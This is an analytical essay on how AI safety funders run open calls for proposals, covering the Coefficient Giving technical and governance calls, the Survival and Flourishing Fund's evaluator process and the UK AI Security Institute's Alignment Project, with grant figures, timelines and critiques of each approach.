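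One objection is that what a funder knows may not match what the world needs. A team that knows about adversarial testing will write a good section on it, receive good proposals, learn more from the projects it funds, and easily recognize similar talent when hiring. Areas that nobody on the team understands get none of these benefits. Mendel conceded that the technical strategy was "currently underdeveloped", and that when the team neglected something, it was often because it lacked the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Mendel's colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas about as large as interpretability and theory.

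One commenter on Mendel's post was more critical, having concluded after three calls with Coefficient that it was capable of funding work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of those problems. The commenter said that the people who could explain the problems were usually asking for money when they did so, which made an honest exchange difficult. The commenter wanted Coefficient to hire someone with this understanding, or to give such people budgets to make grants themselves. This is one person's impression, and researchers disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard ones, but the criticism is consistent with what Coefficient said about its own list.

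Berger and Oehlsen explained in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy had a policy of supporting experts who disagree with it and with each other. Their examples include two papers, from groups it had funded, that pointed to opposite conclusions about whether AI models could help people create biological weapons. A topic list leaves room for that kind of disagreement, because both groups can study the same question, but much less room for people who think the funder has chosen the wrong questions. Berger later warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who fit into the funder's vision.

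The markings were probably a sensible way for a small team to ration its expertise. Eighteen of the 21 areas had no dagger, and projects in the other three could still be funded if they met a high bar. The larger problem is that Open Philanthropy was by far the biggest funder in the field, so researchers could easily read the list as a ranking of what mattered, despite the disclaimer. A funder that sets a high bar for subjects it can't judge should ideally look for projects in those subjects another way, such as by paying outside specialists to find them.

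### What came of it

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the call had helped the technical team increase its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, across more than 200 grants, in 2025. He said the main obstacle to progress had shifted from a lack of useful research directions to a lack of funding and talent, and that the team had released the call in response. The team had also changed how it approved grants under this call to move faster, and other teams were considering similar changes.

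These totals cover everything the technical team funded, including general support for established organizations such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research, which didn't need an open call to be noticed. Staff have given slightly different totals for both years, but all of them imply that giving roughly tripled. Given the $111 million increase, grants made through the call could have totaled far more than the planned $40 million. They could also have totaled less, if established organizations received most of the increase.

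There don't seem to be public figures for this call alone on how many EOIs arrived, how many applicants Open Philanthropy invited to send full proposals, how many of them won grants, or how much it spent. FLI's competition was much smaller, but its success rate can be calculated from published numbers, at about one applicant in eight. The same ratio for this call would be useful, especially for each research area, because it would show whether the stars and daggers changed what people applied for.

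There is some evidence of strong demand. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a November job advertisement, mentions "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. The team hoped that more staff would let it investigate more of the promising proposals it received, "instead of having to aggressively triage". A year earlier, Favaloro had been surprised at how few good projects were ready to fund. Some of this change may be due to a growing field and more capable models to study, but it fits the theory that good projects had been scarce partly because nobody had asked for them.

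Two hundred grants among the team's three grantmakers is about 67 each, or more than one a week. Investigations typically last one to three months, so each person would have to run several at once. On large grants, Mendel often worked with a generalist who handled matters such as whether an organization had a healthy board, so Mendel could concentrate on the research.

It's less clear that the call made each grantmaker more productive. Headcount and grants had both roughly tripled, so grants per person hardly changed. If open calls save a lot of time, we might have expected grants to grow faster than staff. Perhaps they would have if the team hadn't spent part of the year writing a long guide and training new people. Or perhaps three grantmakers would have run short of good proposals without the call, and its main benefit was to keep quality up as the team grew. We can't tell from the totals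 which explanation is right.

The advertisement associates the call with grants for individual projects by academics and independent researchers. One recipient appears to be the computer scientist Huan Sun, whose project features in a notice about Open Philanthropy's funding in Granted AI's grants listing, *1,000+ Opportunities*. Sun's work includes research on the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to conclude that B is A, and on questions that a model can answer only by combining several facts.

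Sun's project illustrates how hard relabelling is to detect. Research on gaps in a model's reasoning could help explain how models generalize from their training, which was one of the call's 21 areas, but a researcher might also study the reversal curse with no interest in safety. Sun had already received money from another safety program that year, for work on defending AI agents from attack, so the call did not draw a complete outsider into the field. Judging whether the call changed much research would require a sample of grantees and some idea of what they would otherwise have done.

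It is also early to judge the results, since a two-year project that began in late 2025 would still have about a year to run. The grants helped the team spend much more money, which was one of its aims, but Berger had cautioned while the call was open that it was not yet clear how the expansion would turn out.

### No second round so far

The November 2025 advertisement listed things the team might do if it could hire more people. The first was to update the call and reopen it periodically, or perhaps keep it open permanently. So the call had not freed up enough time for the team to run it again, at least alongside everything else it wanted to do.

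Coefficient doesn't appear to have reopened the call since. MATS mentions work on future RFPs in its notice for trainees, so the team hasn't abandoned the method, but it now puts more priority on creating new organizations. Berger's letter describes a tension between giving more to existing grantees, which is quick, and helping to start new ones, which is slow but can bring benefits later. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser reports that Coefficient hadn't received good applications to fill some critical gaps. The governance team closed its own call in 2026 to make time for filling such gaps.

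In September 2026 the funder tried to combine open calls with active grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a public call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, aimed at "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The 2025 call had allowed applications for new organizations but held them to a higher bar than other grants, while Project Tailwind focuses on them entirely. It uses an open call to find the right person to lead a project, which is the part of active grantmaking that takes the most staff time.

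## The AI governance call that Coefficient Giving closed in 2026

Open Philanthropy announced its call for proposals on AI governance on July 17, 2024, almost seven months before it opened its technical call in February 2025. AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that could keep AI development safe. Julian Hazell (2024), then on the funder's governance team, wrote in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* that the funder aimed to keep the form open indefinitely.

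The funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed the call on January 25, 2026, after about 18 months, although it expected to spend more on AI governance that year. It had the money to continue but wanted its staff to do other work, so the closure is perhaps the clearest case in AI safety of a funder choosing between an open call and bespoke grants.

### A one-hour form

Open Philanthropy asked for work in six subject areas, and only where it bore on catastrophic risks from AI:

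- technical AI governance, such as evaluating models or protecting their weights from theft
- policy development, which turns ideas into proposals detailed enough for governments to debate and adopt
- frontier company policy, such as incident reporting and outside audits
- international AI governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis and threat modeling, such as forecasting how quickly AI will advance

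Applicants could request money for research, a training program, general support of an existing organization, or other work, such as a website tracking companies' safety commitments. The call described each subject area in a sentence or two with some links, far less than the technical team later wrote about its 21 areas. The short descriptions presumably took less preparation, but they left reviewers more to judge for themselves.

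Applicants first submitted an expression of interest (EOI). Open Philanthropy suggested that people with a plan spend no more than an hour on it, and aimed to answer most EOIs within a week and all within three. Applicants who passed this stage usually then filled in a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether staff would begin a grant investigation. Any investigation that followed was the same as for a bespoke grant.

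Other rules saved staff time. Most unsuccessful applicants got no feedback on their EOIs, whereas the technical team later invited some of its applicants to revise and resubmit. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and Open Philanthropy wanted people with smaller projects to try other funders first. If an investigation took 50 hours regardless of grant size, staff would give out $2,000 per hour of work on a $100,000 grant and $40,000 per hour on a $2 million grant.

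Open Philanthropy counted evaluators' time among a project's costs when it judged cost-effectiveness. It also warned from the start that it might pause intake if it didn't have enough staff to evaluate the expressions of interest properly.

Coefficient Giving set no quota and intended to support anything above its bar, with money from Good Ventures or from more than 20 other donors who had asked to hear about such grants. It doesn't seem to have published how many expressions of interest it received, how many led to full proposals, or how many grants it made, so we can't calculate a success rate or tell whether the volume of applications was a problem.

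### Why it closed

In its closing notice, Coefficient said it would devote more staff time to "proactively identifying and addressing gaps" that might be critical as AI transforms society. It said it was excited about the applications it had funded and would probably run more governance RFPs, but hadn't decided when. Applicants had some warning, since Coefficient's listing on an effective altruism opportunities board had given January 25 as the deadline. Coefficient kept its governance program after closing the call. By contrast, it closed its forecasting call two weeks later, just before winding down the whole forecasting fund.

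The 2024 warning was about receiving more applications than the staff could handle, but the reason given for closing the call in 2026 was that the staff had more valuable work to do. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the team had to close the call to shift to that work, and would have preferred to have enough staff for both. So running the call took a meaningful amount of the team's time, even with a short application form and almost no feedback to applicants.

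Eight weeks before the call closed, Muehlhauser (2025) estimated in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the activities that would make advanced AI go better had no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. The examples included policy advice in neglected countries, software to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, ways for rival companies and countries to de-escalate crises, and technology to verify compliance with AI treaties. Coefficient was looking for recruiters to headhunt founders for such projects, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

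### Proposals, renewals and new organizations

In May 2026, Muehlhauser divided the team's grants by where they came from. Some began as incoming proposals, through an RFP or otherwise, and the investigator often reshaped them. Others were renewals for past grantees, where the team focused on quickly expanding the best ones. The rest went to new organizations that the team had helped create by identifying a critical gap, recruiting a strong founder and helping them start quickly.

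Creating organizations took by far the most staff time per dollar, but the team moved toward this approach because they had come to expect transformative AI sooner and still had no good applications to fill many critical gaps.

In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Sophie Kim (2026) describes how recruiting a founder can go wrong even after a grantmaker has found someone. The recruit puts effort into applying, but the grantmaker realizes during the evaluation that they aren't suitable and has to turn them down. In an open call, applicants plan the project without being paid for it.

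Muehlhauser's account is good evidence that responding to proposals takes less effort than creating organizations, since he manages both. It is weaker evidence for open calls in particular, because he didn't report hours and grouped proposals from RFPs with proposals that arrived in other ways. Renewals also took little effort, and they don't require an open call.

The amount granted in the first year may also be the wrong measure, since new organizations can produce results later. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger accepted that the effort going into new organizations might keep AI giving from rising dramatically in 2026, and preferred long-term growth if he had to choose. He said some of the funder's best grants were far above the funding bar but became possible only after staff recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organization themselves.

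An open call can't do that, because the funder can only choose among the proposals it receives. If nobody who could build treaty-verification technology applies, reading the other proposals faster doesn't help.

The governance call gives some direct evidence of this limit. Open Philanthropy listed an AI incident-tracking database as an example of a project it might fund, and included cybersecurity for model weights in one of the six areas. Both subjects were still on Muehlhauser's list of gaps in December 2025, more than 16 months after the launch. Some people were working on them, but the public request hadn't been enough to produce work of the scale or sophistication that Muehlhauser wanted.

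However, the call was a poor test of whether founders will answer an open call. Coefficient Giving told applicants that new organizations with several objectives would typically be out of scope, and that research projects would usually need a leader with a strong record and the support of an established institution. Someone capable of building a large incident-reporting organization might reasonably have decided not to apply. These rules probably contributed to the lack of good applications for the gaps, and a call written for founders, like Project Tailwind, might attract different people.

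Funders also don't have to think of every new organization themselves. Berger writes in his letter that MATS, now one of the main training programs in AI safety, was a side project of some Stanford students when the funder gave it $250,000 in 2019. The students had decided that such a program should exist. MATS now trains cohorts of around 100 people several times a year.

Kim suggests a way to combine the two approaches. A funder would publish detailed project plans and invite people to apply to carry them out. Reviewers would then only have to judge whether an applicant can run a project the funder has already decided to fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, does something similar in its Launch Sequence. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, doesn't require the author to run the project, and helps find someone who will. This approach could make recruiting founders cheaper,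 but somebody still has to write the plans, and Kim thinks few people can tell what the field needs. People may also work harder on their own plans than on a funder's, which is an old worry of Karnofsky's.

### Why known organizations still need money

Muehlhauser's post drew many critical replies, and the most popular came from the blogger Scott Alexander. He asked why well-known organizations were still short of funds if Coefficient had money it couldn't spend for lack of grantmakers. He named five that could absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study or test AI models; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

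Alexander had sometimes worked as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to study applications and then directs millions of dollars based on their advice. Either this works, and Coefficient should be able to do it too, or it does harm, and the fund should stop.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organization might still have a funding gap. It may want to rely less on Coefficient. Extra money might do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar. The organization may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers, so hiring more wouldn't close all these gaps. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded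 almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

Muehlhauser was more doubtful about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's other choices, knowing something unfavorable about a few grantees and wondering whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently about them. Outsiders can't check this. A third commenter sensibly proposed that Coefficient tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each organization.

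The fund's own figures help answer Alexander's question. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators recommended $34.3 million in its 2025 round, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, then revises the estimates after talking to the others. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, decides how much to defer to each evaluator. Software uses the estimates and Tallinn's decisions to recommend amounts, and Tallinn can make final changes.

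Four of Alexander's five organizations appear on the fund's list:

| Organization | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depended on matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| Tarbell | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | none |

Together they were recommended for about $2.75 million, more than half of which depended on money from other donors. The fund had clearly not filled the gaps Alexander had in mind. It instead spread its money over 89 grants, by Manifund's count, so its average grant was less than a quarter the size of Coefficient's.

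Temporary evaluators may not be faster, either. The 2025 round came to $2.9 million per evaluator. If each worked full-time for one to two months, that is $17 million to $34 million a year, while Muehlhauser expected a new Coefficient grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in the first year. The comparison is crude, because the evaluators may have worked only a few hours a week and the fund's permanent staff also did some of the work. Still, it doesn't suggest that Coefficient is overlooking a much faster method.

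Muehlhauser's best answer was that new staff, at least on the governance team, would spend most of their time on strategy and recruiting founders. Temporary evaluators can assess Palisade or METR, but they are less suited to spending months designing an organization that doesn't exist yet.

If incoming proposals are easier to judge, though, Coefficient might have been able to keep the call open by hiring part-time reviewers while its permanent staff looked for founders. Muehlhauser's replies don't rule this out, and the terms of the call already allowed outside advisers to help evaluate applications. Another commenter noted that using outside help is a standard way for funders to relieve a shortage of reviewers.

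Part-time outside reviewers could have read the governance EOIs, but somebody would still have had to investigate the good ones. Alexander's own open call had this problem. It received 654 applications and funded 42, about one in 16, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). He turned down some promising ideas because there was no way to evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them.

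### Enough grantmakers already?

Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers, estimating that 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and that about 50 were grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organization has ten staff, each grantmaker has only about three organizations to look after. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and renewing a grant to an established group shouldn't take long.

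A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work on AI safety if funded. cb added that some renewals take time for good reason, giving the example of a colleague who had worked closely with a grantee, Heron AI Security, on a list of pressing security problems and new programs to address them. Abramovitch found the argument about potential workers unconvincing, since nearly anyone might work on AI safety with enough funding, and suggested that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects.

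Abramovitch is right that not everyone can be a grantmaker, but the ratio leaves out most of the people grantmakers deal with, because it counts people who already have jobs in the field and not rejected applicants. FLI received eight applications for each grant in 2015, and the FTX Future Fund received about 25. The number of people currently employed in the field is a poor guide to the workload, especially for an open call.

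Hazell wrote of regularly seeing proposals at Coefficient that were plausibly above the bar but were rejected outright or left waiting too long, mostly because there weren't enough grantmakers to evaluate them. Nobody had fully investigated these proposals, and Hazell was encouraging readers to become grantmakers. But if the account is even roughly right, Coefficient had more fundable proposals than it could process, and closing the call meant giving some of them up. This is consistent with Muehlhauser's complaint about missing applications, because a funder can receive too many decent proposals for policy research and still receive none for a crisis hotline between AI companies.

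Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how good the founder-led projects turn out to be. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought this was the key question and hadn't seen evidence to justify much confidence, because building a field is usually very hard. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with creating organizations but offered no comparison with ordinary grants. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to discuss. That may be true, but outsiders have to take the central claim largely on trust.

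Coefficient is also short of grantmakers partly by choice. Muehlhauser said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant millions of dollars would sit unspent for another year, and that the team had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. Yet according to a rejection email that an applicant posted in June, Coefficient's grantmaker and generalist roles drew more than 1,500 applications. Muehlhauser explained that the organization keeps a high bar and often ends a round with fewer hires than planned, in part because managers' time is also scarce. A weak grantmaker could waste a lot of managers' time and money. Even if that justifies a high bar for employees, a funder should at least consider cheaper help for the simpler parts of the job, such as reading EOIs.

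Buhl, who had done some work on incubating organizations, asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly. Buhl guessed that the funder would say founder-led projects were much better than the alternatives, but thought it was usually more effective to found one organization yourself than to get others to found a couple, because it's hard to pass on a vision and anyone talented enough is probably already busy with something as good.

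Hazell replied that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than they had a year earlier, but admitted that this didn't fully answer Buhl. Coefficient's faster approvals also suggest less rigorous investigation, although Kim wrote in July 2026 that its evaluations still regularly took months.

Buhl's suggestion is most attractive for small research grants, where a bad decision mainly wastes the money. It is riskier for political work, because a clumsy campaign can make lawmakers less willing to listen to other groups. The governance call covered both, so Coefficient Giving could probably have used lighter checks for small research grants than for political work.

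### Scores or judgment

While some critics wanted less scrutiny, others wanted more structure. In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post that AI safety funders should score applications against formal written criteria. By then, Open Philanthropy and several other funders had declined to fund the group, and it had ceased operations.

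The author had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Each competition had a published scoring guide. For example, a housing program could get up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling residents in health insurance. A panel of independent judges scored the items that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. The author wanted AI safety funders to do the same, but would let them overrule a score if they explained why.

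Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for the governance call, and applied them "holistically":

| Criterion | What reviewers looked for | Main focus at the EOI stage |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | A plausible way for the project to reduce catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Track record | Success with similar projects, or other signs of promise | Yes |
| Strategic judgment | Good decisions under uncertainty or time pressure | Yes |
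| Project risks | Awareness of the most important ways the project could fail or do harm | No |
| Cost-effectiveness | A reasonable budget, including costs to other people | No |
| Scale | A suitable size for a first grant | No |

Applicants could tell from this what mattered, but not how much each item counted or what a strong answer looked like. In its email rejecting the Center for AI Policy, Open Philanthropy praised the group's work on policy ideas but doubted its political skills and lobbying record. The author could connect the email with at most three of the six criteria, and saw no way to tell how the group compared with those that were funded.

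The author mainly wanted better decisions, but scoring could also save time. If applicants knew the standard, fewer would send unsuitable proposals. Part-time judges could apply a detailed guide more easily than imitate an experienced grantmaker's taste, and a score would partly explain a rejection without anyone having to write feedback. These advantages would be greatest in an open call, where many people answer the same questions.

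The savings might well be smaller than the cost of writing and explaining the scoring guides. The author estimated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's governance grants would provide at least $600,000 a year for this work, enough to employ a couple of people full-time. That is a modest overhead, but Coefficient lacked suitable people more than money, and those who could write a good guide would probably also make good grantmakers.

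Governance work is also much harder to score than housing, where an inspector can count beds. The author conceded that it isn't clear what it would mean for a governance research paper to succeed, since citations and praise from other researchers are weak evidence of whether it made the world safer. A funder could count meetings with congressional staff, but one grantmaker objected that groups might then arrange hundreds of pointless meetings. The author proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well. That would help, but somebody would have to judge the quality, which would bring back much of the work and subjectivity that the scores were supposed to remove.

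Scores are probably most useful for the first screening, where the governance team already judged applications mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. They would be less useful in a full investigation, when the grantmaker may change the budget or persuade the applicant to do something different, and they wouldn't help find founders who haven't applied.

*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests an option that takes less work, in which funders record why each application did well or badly and then publish the totals. Applicants to the governance call would have learned, for example, whether most EOIs failed because of a weak theory of change or a thin track record. A reviewer who has just read an EOI could record the reasons in about a minute, which adds up to about 17 hours for every 1,000 EOIs.

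## The Alignment Project, a call run by the UK government with other funders

On July 30, 2025, two weeks after Open Philanthropy closed the form for its technical call, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project. AISI is a government research body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safe. Its call offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and occasionally more, for research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and control (stopping them from doing harm even if they try to). Universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply.

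The Alignment Project had many more funders than earlier calls in AI safety, which had one or two. AISI started with nine partners and more than £15 million, and by February 2026 it had 15 partners and £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners include government bodies in Canada and Australia, foundations, venture investors, and technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, because it wanted independent teams to test different approaches.

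### One selection process for 16 funders

Applicants filled in one form on a British government website. AISI screened all the applications, chose a shortlist and organized the final review. In that review, each partner could also score the full applications by its own criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

This spares a partner most of the work of running a call. The partner doesn't have to write the list of topics, publicize it or turn down 700 people, and can spend its time on the hundred or so proposals most likely to deserve money. Open Philanthropy got much the same benefit from FLI's competition in 2015, but through an informal arrangement that took up a lot of Lempel's time.

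The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) used the Alignment Project in this way. It funded four projects in Canada at $165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One will estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect, a topic Open Philanthropy had starred in its own call. Three of the four lead researchers already held CIFAR chairs, so the money in Canada mostly went to people CIFAR already knew. These researchers may still have proposed work that CIFAR would not otherwise have seen.

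Having investors in the coalition also let AISI accept companies. AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that universities and nonprofits would typically receive grants, while a company might receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business. The government alone would have found it harder to fund some of these companies, because British subsidy rules could disqualify a business that had received more than £315,000 in certain government grants over three years.

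Amazon's cloud computing arm contributed £5 million in credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). When AISI announced the £27 million total, it didn't separate cash from credits, so the average award of £450,000 across 60 projects is only a rough guide to what researchers received.

The main disadvantage for applicants was that they couldn't know in advance who would fund them or on what terms. Partners could use their own grant agreements, and AISI said any limits on publishing the research would depend on the funder and the project. A university scientist might well want to know about such limits before writing a proposal.

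### From 800 applications to 60 awards

Applicants began with an expression of interest (EOI) of up to 1,200 words: 500 on the problem and how they would solve it, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. They also listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work. The EOI was four times as long as Open Philanthropy's. The call received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

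AISI assessed them on five criteria:

- relevance: whether the proposal addresses a clear problem within the program's aims
- feasibility: whether the plan is realistic in the time and budget proposed
- innovation: whether it goes beyond small improvements to existing work
- actionability: whether it will produce something that policymakers, companies or other researchers can use
- capacity: whether the team and its resources are likely to deliver

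An application had to meet all five criteria. AISI didn't say how much each would count in choosing between good applications, and told applicants that it judged EOIs "holistically".

None of the five criteria covers whether the research would happen without the money. Alignment Project applicants only had to explain briefly in their budget statement why they needed help. For its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000, AISI asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to its *Grants* page.

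This leaves room for relabelling, especially because AISI wanted to attract scientists who had never considered the subject and would naturally bring their existing methods. One winning project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will test an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that Silverstein had already developed with a colleague. They hope it will make the results of training easier to predict and steer, which would be useful for safety. But they might have wanted to test it at scale anyway, and reviewers couldn't have used the five criteria to tell whether they did.

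AISI shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and 60 of those won awards, so about one applicant in 13 succeeded. In 2015, FLI's reviewers let a quarter of applicants through the first stage and then funded half of them. AISI therefore made a larger share of its rejections at the first stage, and only 41 teams wrote a full application without winning an award.

The winners work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, for instance, are economists who study rules and incentives and will apply that work to designing rules for AI systems. A grantmaker in AI safety might never have thought to contact them. Another winner, LawZero, is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design.

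Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which AISI set up to guide the program's direction and research focus. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onward, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. But the field is small, so a government funder advised by leading experts will sometimes receive applications from their organizations.

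Applications came from 42 countries, but the 60 projects are in only eight. AI research is concentrated in a few countries, so this may reflect where the best proposals came from. Without a breakdown of applications by country, we can't tell whether applicants elsewhere did worse than expected.

AISI's topic list had the same bias as Open Philanthropy's. In the LessWrong post *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had described some areas in more detail because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Many of the questions concerned scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. AISI told readers not to treat the level of detail as a ranking and pointed them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for other ideas.

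### Help from a research sponsor

Between the two stages, AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helped them turn the EOI into a full application over about four weeks. This was the most unusual part of the process. The sponsor could suggest a clearer aim or a better method, point out risks, match the budget to the research, and check the application before submission.

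Grantmakers give much the same help when they shape a bespoke grant, but AISI offered it to 101 applicants at once. Open Philanthropy's "revise and resubmit" replies were a much more limited version of this. AISI had already tried sponsors in its Challenge Fund, where they typically worked with applicants for two weeks.

A panel then reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to favor a proposal you helped write. It also didn't let sponsors tell applicants the result. At Coefficient, by contrast, the investigator who shapes a grant also recommends it.

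The separation protects applicants from an overenthusiastic or hostile sponsor, but it meant that AISI's panel had to decide without hearing from the person who knew most about the applicant. After a month of conversations, a sponsor knows whether an applicant responds well to criticism and understands the weak points of the plan.

Sponsors did have some influence earlier, because AISI also used them to judge the quality of the EOIs, the stage at which most applicants failed. In its first grant program, on the safety of AI in areas such as energy and healthcare, AISI instead had more than 150 outside reviewers choose a shortlist of 82. An expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI then selected 20 projects. A quarter of that shortlist won funding, compared with 60 percent in the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project's rate may be higher because sponsors improved the proposals, or because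 AISI had more money for each project on the shortlist.

Relying on its own experts also meant that AISI's researchers spent time on grants that they could have spent on research. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, said that he and the alignment team had reviewed the applications themselves. Even five hours with each shortlisted applicant would add up to about 500 hours. The work continues after the award. AISI told applicants that reporting typically includes a monthly call with the sponsor, which would mean 60 calls a month for 60 projects.

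### Rules that treat everyone alike

AISI answered applicants' questions publicly rather than individually, so that no applicant would gain an unfair advantage. Anyone could email a question until August 13, two weeks after the launch, and AISI would remove the details of the project and publish a general answer. EOIs were due four weeks after questions closed, so anyone who began writing in late August had to rely on the answers to other people's questions.

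Shared answers save a lot of staff time when 800 people apply, but they work less well when they are confusing. AISI told applicants that projects it funded directly should last four to six months, but that projects across the program should last six to 24 months. It repeated the shorter figure in *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* as a reason for refusing to pay for long-term equipment. AISI's parent department then gave a two-year grant to a team in Germany, so the shorter limit evidently wasn't strict. An applicant who had taken it seriously may have asked for too little, a mistake that a short phone call would have prevented.

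Teams funded by AISI also had to accept its standard grant agreement without negotiation. Researchers own what they develop, but the Alignment Project can use it without paying. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. AISI avoided the work Open Philanthropy's staff had done to arrange lower overhead costs with individual universities. It let applicants claim a flat 20 percent of labor costs for overheads, and promised to process their awards faster if they did.

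The payment rules are probably the hardest on small teams. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones, so the team has to cover salaries first. A university can easily do that, but a new nonprofit may have no savings. AISI would consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances.

Even this was an improvement, because AISI's Challenge Fund originally paid researchers only when they finished their projects. AISI announced in 2025 that the fund had switched to monthly payments after three months of feedback from potential applicants. So a public funder can respond to complaints, but it tends to change the rule for everyone, whereas a private grantmaker can send one struggling grantee the money early.

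Foreign teams also had to convert their budgets into pounds at the exchange rate on the day they applied, and AISI paid in pounds. It didn't allow budgets to include a contingency, so if the pound fell, the team would have to cover the loss. AISI also wouldn't pay the legal and administrative costs of setting up a new organization. An established university department can manage under these rules, but they would suit the kind of founders Muehlhauser was looking for poorly.

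AISI let applicants revise their budgets between the two stages, ask for computing power as well as money, and request a later start if they needed time to hire. Independent researchers could also apply and might be matched with an institution that would manage the grant.

### Planned and actual dates

AISI planned to finish the whole process in under four months. The planned dates below come from AISI's *How to apply*.

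| Step | Planned date | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for EOIs | September 10, 2025 | More than 800 applications |
| First-stage results | September 17 | 101 applicants shortlisted |
| Deadline for full applications | October 15 | Sponsors helped applicants beforehand |
| Funding decisions | November 5–19 | AISI still short of money on November 27 |
| Public announcement | No date given | February 20, 2026 |

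The first stage was especially ambitious. If one reviewer had spent 15 minutes on each application, the reading would have taken about 200 hours, or a full week for five people, although reviewers could have started on any applications that arrived early. Fifteen minutes also isn't much time to judge a proposal on five criteria.

On November 27, eight days after the last planned date for decisions, Irving (2025) wrote on Bluesky that about 100 applications were very promising but AISI was £13 million to £17 million short of the money to fund them. Some applicants may have had an answer by then, but AISI clearly hadn't settled how much of the shortlist it could support.

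The UK government announced the 60 awards and named OpenAI and Microsoft as new partners on February 20, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). It timed the news for the last day of an international AI summit in India, so the date is a poor measure of when applicants heard. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, had already announced on February 10 that three of its research leaders had won a two-year grant, enough for five people to study whether AI models can detect that someone is testing them. The three must have known by then and could have known weeks earlier.

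This team waited at most five months after the deadline, compared with the planned eight to ten weeks. That isn't unusually slow for a government program.

The delay may have been worthwhile, because AISI could show potential partners a list of proposals that its experts had already checked. Such a list is much easier to raise money for than a call that hasn't opened. Partners added £12 million by February, slightly less than the low end of the gap. That might have nearly covered the whole shortlist, but only 60 projects won awards. The panel may have rejected some proposals on their merits, or budgets may have grown as applicants worked with their sponsors.

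### Why there was no second round in 2026

The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, and in March AISI still told readers of its *Our priority research areas* page to expect one. By August, AISI said on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run further academic grant programs. It gave no reason for the change and no details of the later programs, and it doesn't appear to have announced a direct replacement.

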